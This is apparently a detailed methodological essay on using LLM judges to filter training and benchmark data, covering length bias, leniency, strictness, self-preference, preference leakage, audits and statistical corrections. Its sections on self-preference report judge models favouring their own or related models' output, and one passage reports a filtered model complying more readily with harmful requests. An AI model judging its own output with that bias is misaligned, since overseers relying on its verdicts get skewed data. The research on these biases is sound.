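A longer answer has more chances to satisfy each rule, and judges also tend to favour length for its own sake. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans that an LLM would grade. The plans became much longer, which they attribute to both causes, so they penalised any plan over 750 words.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won in about 74% of the pairs with a clear winner. The winners in these pairs were on average 13 or 14 words longer than the losers. Some of the longer summaries may have deserved to win because they covered more of the article.

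*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality with two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer is the shorter one with filler added. In the other, the shorter answer is a truncated version of the longer one, so the longer one is better. Three judges favoured the padded answers, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly penalised padding (−0.12). All four recognised the complete answer as better in at least 88% of the truncated pairs. Padding also tends to bias stronger judges less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the bias caused by a fixed string of harmless padding was 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for much stronger ones.

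In a dataset like OpsLLM's, a length bias would favour padded answers over correct ones that consist of a single command. But a filter's design can have the opposite effect, as in MUCH, where the consensus rule tended to remove long answers.

Judges can also miss errors in polished answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. The answer that looked more informative was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right on more than 65% of all pairs. When the researchers raised the 32% share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. If we take the two accuracies to be 66% and 52%, the judges were right on about 91% of pairs when the informative-looking answer was correct and only 13% when it was wrong, so they apparently chose that answer almost every time. A text filter may do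 better, since these judges often neglected the image, but its overall accuracy on a pool with few polished wrong answers would conceal the same weakness.

### Leniency

A lenient filter keeps most good items but also most bad ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check LLM-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

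Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a filter can agree with the experts on most comments and still miss most of the invalid ones. Out of every 1,000 comments, a filter that accepts 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones would discard 37 valid comments and 19 invalid ones. Two-thirds of the discarded comments would be valid, and the share of valid comments would rise only from 92.5% to about 94%. The filter would agree with the experts on 91% of the comments, less than the 92.5% it would reach by accepting everything.

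*OSReward* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models that judge whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task as finished. A filter could similarly accept an answer that correctly explains the first half of a repair but leaves out the rest.

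The examples in the prompt can make a judge more lenient. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, accept or reject 200 answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four labelled examples in the prompt:

| Labels on the examples | Answers accepted | Bad answers accepted (of 87) | Good answers rejected (of 113) | Agreement with people |
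|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted close to that share with every set except the one with mostly "accept" labels, which roughly doubled the number of bad answers it accepted. With that set, the judge still agreed with people about as often as with the others, because it also rejected fewer good answers. A second dataset showed the same pattern.

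The lenient set also had a different mix of question types, which could have contributed. But in a separate test with one example in the prompt, "accept" examples again led to higher scores, including in a set with the usual mix of question types. This could affect filters like MedFact's, which add the most similar expert-labelled examples to each prompt. If the retrieved examples are mostly "accept" for one topic and mostly "reject" for another, the filter could be unjustifiably lenient on the first topic.

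### Strictness

Some judges err in the opposite direction, by being too strict. Goel and colleagues had experts and three leading models decide whether research plans satisfied specific requirements. The models agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "violated" labels, but with only 22% to 49% of their "satisfied" labels.

Suppose a filter has error rates like those of GPT-5-Thinking on one set of plans, and 75% of the pool is good. It would keep 29% of the good items and 5% of the bad ones. About 95% of the kept items would be good, but the filter would have discarded 71% of the good items.

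The experts, rather than the models, may have applied the wrong standard. They generally accepted a requirement if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. Under the paper's main grading prompt, a requirement fails if the relevant part of the plan violates any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient. If the models used that prompt in this comparison, they were applying stricter rules than the experts. Builders who see one-sided disagreement should check whether the experts and the filter treat partial success the same way before trying another model.

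### Text by the judge and its relatives

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) drew attention to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. In their experiments on news summaries, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested self-preference in a setting much closer to a data filter. Judges checked one answer at a time against rules that a program could verify. On coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own rule-breaking answers 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. The worked example at the start of this section assumes a ratio of 3.

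GPT-5's figure looks worse than it is because its verdicts were right 97% of the time. It rarely passed faulty code from other models, so a few extra mistakes on its own code could produce a very high ratio. The bias was much weaker on simple instructions such as avoiding commas, where most judges' ratios were not clearly above 1. On medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 too high relative to how it scored other models, while the two Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own answers.

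In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that most measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that can't solve a problem often fails to notice that its own answer is wrong, but it might be just as likely to miss the error in another model's answer. To test this, they repeated four earlier sets of experiments, including Panickssery and colleagues', and replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. In most cases, the judge voted for the replacement almost as often as it had voted for its own answer. On average, these votes accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for them.

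Roytburg and colleagues' control is stricter than that of Pombal and colleagues, who grouped the coding answers by difficulty but didn't match them question by question. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, so difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the ratio. Roytburg and colleagues' judges were also mostly older and smaller, and they compared pairs of answers.

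The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because the filter lets bad items through in either case. If the judge favours its own style, a different model may catch the errors. But if the problem is too hard for the judge, another model of similar ability will probably miss them too, so the filter needs a stronger judge or a reference answer.

A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four families of open models supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Familiarity may be one cause, since the judges found each token of their own family's text about twice as predictable on average, and accounting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026)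 made a similar comparison and found preferences of 2.6% and 3.8%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which had models rank answers to medical questions, found that every judge ranked its own answer 0.3 to 2.9 places higher than outside judges did.

A general preference for model-written text could matter more than any of these, since the pool to be filtered often mixes human and model writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge strongly favoured AI-written stories over human-written ones, while human raters did not, although neither knew the authorship. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share this preference and found no detectable extra preference for their own writing. If that holds for web pages and technical answers, switching to another company's model as the filter won't stop model-written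 text from displacing human writing.

### Preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when the model that generates training data is related to the model that judges the result. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

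Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other averages 50%, so its score is 10/50, or 20%. The final score is the mean of the two students' scores.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
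|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores are for one student model, Mistral-7B, trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini. With GPT-4o and Llama as the teachers, leakage was close to zero. The leakage score also fell, from 23.6% to 5.2%, when the teachers ranked pairs of answers for training instead of writing the answers. Ranking answers is closer to what a filter does, so a filter may pass on less of its bias than a generator does.

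The teachers could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could identify which of the three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy. The students had therefore picked up features of their teachers' writing, and a judge can favour those features without identifying the writer. Builders who use one model to write the candidates, filter them and grade the finished model could mistake that shared style for an improvement in quality.

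### Dialects, languages and viewpoints

The rules themselves can exclude a group. OpsLLM's requirement of "linguistic consistency" would probably reject a correct answer that explains an English command in a mix of Hindi and English. A rule requiring a neutral tone could remove a well-argued minority view while keeping a weaker statement of the majority view. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 judge biases, including gender and race biases, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of them.

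Biases against small groups are particularly hard to see in overall agreement with the experts. Suppose 5% of the items are in a regional dialect, half of the items in every group are good, and the filter keeps 60% of the good dialect items but 90% of the other good ones. The extra rejections lower overall agreement by only 0.75 percentage points, but the dialect's share of the good items falls from 5% in the pool to 3.4% in the filtered dataset.

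### Testing for bias

The most direct test is to compute the share of good items kept and the share of bad items kept for each group that matters. In the last example, a random sample of 1,000 items would include only about 25 good dialect items. If the filter kept 15 of them, the 95% interval for the true share kept would run from 41% to 77%. That interval is narrow enough to reveal a large gap between groups, but experts would need to label extra dialect items to measure the gap well.

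Texts don't fall into natural groups by length, so *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) suggests subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each text and checking whether the difference grows with length. On simulated data with a built-in length bias, this test found the bias after five steps of other checks, including agreement and consistency, had missed it.

These tests can only find biases that the experts don't share. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives an example in which a suitable title for an article and a long, incoherent text that happens to include a title both have a reference label of 10 out of 10. A filter that also gave high scores to rambling text would appear to agree perfectly with those labels.

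Paired items avoid this problem because builders know what they changed. They can add filler to an answer, remove its formatting or translate it into a dialect, then check whether the verdict changes. They need to test many items, because a bias can raise the scores of some texts and lower those of others. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude rated one text about chess 0.77 points higher when it was labeled as a rival model's work, while Gemini rated another text 0.28 points lower under the same kind of label.

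To test for self-preference, builders can have several models judge the same items, as Awuni and colleagues did. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers a support score of 0.497, while the other three judges gave them only 0.421 on average. Yi's answers were weaker than the others, and the Yi judge overrated them. Its score alone would not have shown this, because the score was almost exactly the neutral value of 0.5.

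### Do the remedies work?

Hiding authorship takes little effort and removes one source of bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. The average score was about 0.4 points higher when a set was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection. Without labels, the eight judges that used enough of the scale showed no overall self-preference after the researchers accounted for quality. But these items contained no model-written prose, so the judges had no writing style to favour. The studies of AI-written stories and preference leakage show that bias can persist even when the judge isn't told who wrote a text.

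Balancing the examples in the prompt takes just as little effort. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the judge's acceptance rate with balanced examples stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate on both datasets, but the judge still wrongly accepted many items and wrongly rejected many others.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled. The table shows how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a model trained on GPT-4's output than it wrongly favoured the competitor.

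| Remedy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Debiasing prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration with a separate held-out set | 7.3 |

The only remedy that made a large difference was using additional held-out data to estimate the bias and adjust the judge's scores. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style or format did help in another of their experiments, cutting one leakage score from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. The two results come from different judges and measures, so builders would need to test rewriting on their own data. If it works, the filter can judge the rewritten answers while the dataset keeps the originals.

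Panels of judges reduce some biases, but much of the bias remains. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Jain and colleagues rejected a comment if at least 4 of their 14 judges called it invalid. This rule kept 95.5% of the valid comments but caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote.

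Changing what the judge has to do may correct strictness or leniency more effectively than adding judges. Goel and colleagues found that small graders were too lenient, and that prompting them to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it brought them closer to a larger model's verdicts. OSReward suggests telling judges explicitly to verify that a task is complete, but leaves this for future work.

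When the bias affects only a known group, builders can also set a separate confidence threshold for that group or have experts read only that group's items. In the example with human-written and model-written items, one expert working at OpsLLM's pace would need about five hours to read the 600 model-written items that passed the filter. That would be enough to find 150 of the 200 bad items in the dataset.

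## Do filtered datasets turn out better?

A filter can remove many bad items without improving a dataset if it also removes too many good ones. Experts can read a sample of the kept items to estimate how many bad items remain, and a sample of the rejected items to estimate how many good items were lost. Builders can also train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, then compare them on a test made without the filter.

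Checks of rejected items are the evidence most often missing. Cho and Lee had people judge 120 facts their filter had rejected, but few of the other builders discussed so far did anything similar. OpsLLM's paper reports none of these checks on its finished dataset. The time required can't be the main reason for skipping them. At OpsLLM's labelling pace, one expert could read 100 rejected items in about 48 minutes, whereas each training run in the biology experiment described below took about 15,600 hours of graphics-processor time.

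### What experts found in the kept and rejected items

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* to test whether a model's predictions are logically consistent. For example, a model that predicts a golden retriever is a dog should also predict it is a mammal. They generated 2,000 candidates for each of five datasets by inserting facts from two databases into sentence templates, which can produce clumsy, obscure or false statements. They kept an item only if an OpenAI model judged its statements to be grammatical, unambiguous, true and about well-known things. Between 915 and 1,468 items per dataset passed.

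Two annotators judged 50 candidates from each dataset. In every dataset, each annotator approved at least 88% of the items the filter had kept, which is the filter's precision. These estimates are rough because the filter kept only 22 to 38 of each 50 candidates. The lowest, 22 out of 25, has a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 96%.

Richardson and colleagues drew these samples before filtering, so the annotators also judged the items that the filter rejected. The paper doesn't report how many of those were good, but its percentages are enough to work it out. In the table, an item counts as good if both annotators approved it. Some counts are ranges because the paper doesn't report how often both annotators objected to the same item.

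| Dataset | Kept | Good items kept | Rejected | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity (chains of facts) | 28 | 28 | 22 | 15 |
| Forward implication | 22 | 19 to 20 | 28 | 19 to 20 |
| Mutual exclusivity | 38 | 35 to 36 | 12 | 6 to 7 |
| Negation | 23 | 21 to 22 | 27 | 9 to 10 |
| Spatial exclusivity | 25 | 20 to 22 | 25 | 1 to 3 |

Across the five datasets, 50 to 55 of the 114 rejected items were good, so the filter rejected roughly 30% of all the good items. On chains of facts, every item it kept was good, but it rejected about a third of the good ones. On spatial exclusivity, it had its lowest precision but rejected almost no good items.

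These losses may not matter much, because the databases can supply more candidates. But the counts don't show which of the four rules caused the losses. If the filter applied a stricter standard than the annotators for what counts as well known, the benchmark now covers more familiar things than its builders intended. Reading the 50 or so good items it rejected would show whether this happened.

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, report how many bad items their filter removed, but not how many good ones it removed with them. They were testing ways to teach a model the contents of technical manuals, and some of their test questions were incomplete or made no sense out of context. Llama-3.1-70B rated each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those that scored 10. This removed 26% of the pairs for one manual and 32% for the other.

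Domain experts read 100 pairs, 50 for each manual, and found that 24 were badly formed. The filter removed 17 of these 24 (about 71%, with an interval from 51% to 85%). If it removed pairs from the sample at the same rate as from the full sets, it removed about 29 of the 100, including about 12 of the 76 good pairs. The share of badly formed pairs would then have fallen from 24% to about 10%.

That is a clear improvement, but the remaining flawed questions could still affect a close comparison. Of the 313 questions left for the first manual, the new method gave acceptable answers to 271 when it could consult retrieved passages, and the best rival did so for 265. By the same reasoning, about 22 of the 313 were still badly formed, several times the six-question gap between the methods.

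### Models trained with and without a filter

FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 dataset, contains pages selected by a classifier trained on Llama-3-70B's scores for educational value, which ran from 0 to 5. Its builders kept pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. They then trained models of the same size on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

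The builders chose the cut-off of 3 based on how the trained models performed, rather than on how well the filter agreed with people. A stricter cut-off further improved the models' results on knowledge and reasoning tests, but considerably worsened them on tests of everyday common sense. So even if educational value were scored perfectly, the best cut-off would depend on what the model is for.

In 2025, Ali and colleagues extended this approach to 35 languages. Models trained on the text they selected did better than models trained on text chosen by the hand-written rules of a later FineWeb release, and their filter kept more of the text. Because this comparison is between two filters, it shows that model-based selection can beat simple rules but doesn't measure how much filtering helps overall.

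In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on a much smaller dataset. Customer support staff at the rental company Airbnb rated an AI assistant's suggested replies while they worked, and marked which help documents were relevant. An LLM then discarded examples that didn't follow the prompt, or in which the ratings conflicted with what the staff member had told the customer. It removed 14.3% of the examples before the researchers trained the document search, and 34.5% before they trained the model that writes replies.

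| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Relevance of the top 8 documents | 0.394 | 0.402 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.112 | 0.131 |
| Factual correctness of replies | 0.880 | 0.880 |

Zhao and colleagues treat the first and fourth rows as real gains and the others as statistically unchanged. Since the filtered models trained on fewer examples, the amount of data can't explain the gains. A control run with the same number of examples removed at random would have shown how much the choice of examples mattered. Still, it is useful to be able to train on a third fewer examples without making the replies worse.

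However, three of the figures in the "without filter" column (0.670, 0.394 and 0.112) are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a model trained on different annotations, which other annotators had made offline. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the match. If the figures belong to that model, the two gains combine the effect of the filter with the effect of better annotations. The evidence that this filter improved the models is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

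### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers filter data to make a model worse at something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted an open model that lacked specialist knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Anyone can download an open model and retrain it, and earlier safeguards had not survived much retraining. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

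The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from papers selected by experts. The strong version removed every flagged document. The weaker version passed flagged documents to the second stage, a small classifier that determined which ones to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues trained this classifier on about 198,000 documents. Roughly 37% had labels from the experts' collections, and Llama had labelled another 30%, mostly ordinary web pages. The rest were papers that another model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same knowledge outside a scientific journal.

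On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The word list's precision on the training data was probably much lower, because more than a third of the test documents were targets, far more than one would expect on the web. The researchers report no precision or recall for the classifier, and they didn't measure either stage on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

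They over-filtered on purpose because a missed document could teach the model what they wanted to keep from it. The classifier removed a document if it rated any part as more than about 1% likely to be a target. The strong filter alone removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage that used higher-quality text. Adding the classifier lowered the final-stage figure to 5.0%. With a cut-off of 50% instead of 1%, the filter and classifier together removed only 0.9% in the main stage and 2.0% in the final stage.

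Many of the removed documents were harmless. They included a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues read a small number of the removed documents and, based on those, say their false-positive rates are probably high.

The table shows how the models did. Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. The second test is harder because the model has to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

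| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, no options shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list in both stages of training | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering removed 40% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the first test, and nearly all of it on the second. The differences between the three filters are small enough to be due to chance. On the first test's original public questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

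Two of the filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on the general tests, but this doesn't mean that filtering improved them. Nearly all of the 1.8-point gain in the third row comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. That test seems to be sensitive to small changes in training, since scores on it also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers briefly trained two of the models on multiple-choice questions. It's fairer to say that over-filtering did no visible harm, though none of the four tests would show, for example, that a model had been trained on less text about the economic effects of the pandemic.

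The filtered models also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. *DETER* (2026), which filtered out medical text, reports a less durable effect. After retraining on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, its largest filtered model reached the same prediction error as an unfiltered model. The two results may be compatible, because a model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing, and so predict it better, long before it learns many specific facts.

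### Does closer agreement with people produce better models?

To test this directly, researchers would apply several filters to the same data, measure how well each agrees with experts, and train a model on each result. None of the studies above did this. O'Brien and colleagues came close. They also trained a model with the 50% cut-off, which could have shown whether a much more selective filter works as well, but they left it out of their comparison. *DETER* didn't vary the quality of its classifier either.

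Indirect evidence suggests that a filter's overall agreement with the labels is a poor guide to how well it works. O'Brien and colleagues' word list matched the labels on only 55% of the test documents. A filter that removed nothing would have matched 64% of them, but it would have left the model with all the knowledge they wanted to remove. The word list worked because it missed few dangerous web pages, and nearly all of its mistakes were discarding harmless ones, which are easy to replace. Rathi and Radford likewise found that filtering out medical text can still work with noisy labels if the model gets enough training.

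Following people's judgements more closely can also improve one quality while worsening another. When Zhao and colleagues trained only on replies that support staff had clearly preferred, the model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they also required that the staff member had used the reply, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137.

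A filter can work as intended and still not produce the desired model. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. When prompts contained examples of harmful answers, this model was more likely than its unfiltered counterpart to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which take no special knowledge. If they are right, a more accurate filter wouldn't have helped.

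Agreement with experts still matters a great deal for benchmarks, because a flawed question makes the measurement wrong. It also matters for training data when the test questions passed through the same filter, as OpsLLM's did, because the test may miss the filter's errors. *DETER* acknowledges a similar risk. The classifier that selected its training data also defined some of its test data, so the two may have the same blind spots.

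The Apertus team chose its classifier using volunteers' labels, but Coles and colleagues don't report how closely any candidate matched those labels, or whether a different choice would have led to a better model. Volunteers' labels can also be a weak standard, as those from Essential-Web's annotators may have been.

Such a comparison takes little effort and should at least eliminate the worst candidates. To choose between two that agree with the volunteers equally often, builders could train a small model on the data each one selects and test both models on questions from another source. The results would help show which candidate's mistakes do more harm.

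## How should a filter be audited, corrected for and kept current?

Builders can audit a finished filter by having experts label fresh random samples of the items it kept and the items it rejected. They should freeze the rules and the threshold first, because any later change creates a different filter that the audit doesn't cover. They should also mix the two samples and hide the filter's decisions from the experts.

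### What a small sample can rule out

If experts read 100 kept items and find nothing wrong, up to 3% of the dataset could still be bad, because a dataset with 3% bad items yields a clean sample of 100 about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). After n items without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n.

| Items read, no errors found | Share of bad items could still be |
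|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a filter fails its audit, revising it and auditing again until a sample comes out clean makes it more likely to pass by luck. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes this mistake in legal document review, where teams repeatedly sample the unread documents and stop once a sample contains nothing relevant. If 3% of a dataset is bad and the revisions don't change that, there is a 22% chance that at least one of five samples of 100 will be clean. Builders who plan for up to five audits could require about 150 clean items in each, which brings that chance back to about 5%.

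Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely also makes sense. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a literature review, used an LLM to screen papers and then to rescreen 2,497 that it had rejected with medium or high confidence. The second screening flagged 154 for further review. The researchers then sampled 150 of the other 2,343, choosing medium-confidence rejections at a higher rate. The sample contained 60 of these and 90 high-confidence rejections. Nine of the 60 needed further review, so the researchers searched for more and recovered 12 papers. They accepted the high-confidence rejections as they stood, although even a clean sample of 90 would be consistent with an error rate of 3.3%. The second screening and the audit together supplied 37 of the 580 papers in the collection, or about 6%.

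### The share accepted is not the share that is good

If a filter accepts 40% of a pool, it is tempting to conclude that 40% of the pool is good. But the accepted items include some bad ones and leave out some good ones, and the two errors cancel only by coincidence. Suppose the filter accepts 90% of good items (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its specificity). A pool of 10,000 items must then look like this:

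| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 2,571 | 286 | 2,857 |
| Bad items | 1,429 | 5,714 | 7,143 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

Only 28.6% of the pool is good. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the general correction in 1978, for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If θ is the share of good items, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the share accepted is

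p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.286.

The denominator is Youden's J, the same quantity that shrinks measured differences between pools.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to LLM judges and shows when the uncorrected figure is too high or too low. For the filter above, the share accepted overestimates the share of good items when less than two-thirds of the pool is good, and underestimates it when more than two-thirds is. For example, the filter would accept only 83% of items from a source where 90% are good.

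### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The two rates are estimated from a limited number of expert labels, so the corrected figure is less certain than the share accepted. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose experts label 200 random items and find 57 good and 143 bad, and the filter's rates on them are 0.9 and 0.8. The interval for the share of good items then runs from about 21% to 36%. An interval that ignored the filter's errors would run from 39% to 41% and miss the true value.

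However, the experts have already found that 57 of 200 random items are good, or 28.5%. The margin of error is about 6.3 points for that figure and about 7.5 for the corrected one, so here the builders would get a more precise estimate from the expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the pool is good. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

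The correction is more useful when builders already have labels from a pool with a different share of good items. It stays valid as long as the filter's two rates are the same in both pools, but they may differ. If the filter in the example rejected only 70% of bad items in a new pool, it would accept 47% of that pool, and correcting with the old rates would give an estimate of 39% good items when the true share is 28.6%.

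In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that one judge grading biology answers had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Errors in the assumed rates are divided by J, so a low J magnifies them. In one biology comparison, using the same rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, which for a data filter would mean reporting it for each source.

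*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which an LLM judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with a shopping or booking-style transaction agent, although people had confirmed 23. When the judge flags nothing, the formula returns zero or less, so it can't recover any of the defects. The rates also have to describe the same unit as the verdicts. For instance, the rate at which a judge finds types of defect can't be used to correct a count of individual faulty messages.

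*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction more carefully. The researchers used an LLM to identify similar comments among 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. Against known labels, the LLM correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (specificity). With these error rates, if it had called 5% of all pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 2%. The researchers calculated intervals by recalculating the result 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the papers and both error rates each time. They state that the method assumes the error rates are constant across all pairs.

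### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same ingredients differently. It takes the filter's average verdict over the whole pool and adjusts it by the average gap between the experts and the filter on a labelled sample:

estimate = share accepted in the pool + average of (expert label − verdict) in the sample

Suppose a filter accepts 40% of a pool. In a random sample of 200 items from that pool, it accepts 84 (42%), while experts call 60 (30%) good. The filter's rate in the sample is 12 percentage points too high, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates that 40% − 12% = 28% of the pool is good. The experts' labels alone would give 30%, but the filter accepts a larger share of the sample than of the pool, and PPI corrects for that difference.

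*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the verdicts get. With a weight of zero, the estimate is the experts' 30%. With full weight it is 28%. A useless filter gets almost no weight, so it does little harm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares these methods and finds PPI++ more efficient than Rogan and Gladen's correction. The same is true of the filter in the example:

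| How builders use 200 expert labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 7.5 points |
| Random items, ignoring the filter | 6.3 points |
| PPI | 5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 4.8 points |
| 100 kept items and 100 rejected items | 4.5 points |

The last row is the ordinary audit. Builders multiply the share of good items in each sample by the size of the group that sample came from, then add the results. This is the best choice for most data filters because it needs no special software and also measures the quality of the kept items. None of these methods cleans the dataset, because they can show that about 1,429 of the 4,000 kept items are bad but not which ones.

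### Spending expert labels where the model is unsure

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, go further by choosing which items the experts label. Their method, Confidence-Driven Inference, works as follows:

1. An LLM labels every item and states its confidence.
2. A small model learns from the first expert labels how often the LLM is wrong at each level of confidence.
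3. Each item gets a probability of going to an expert, which is higher where the LLM is more likely to be wrong.
4. The final estimate gives more weight to labelled items that had a low chance of selection.

For a simple average, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) · Σ [λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) · ξᵢ/πᵢ].

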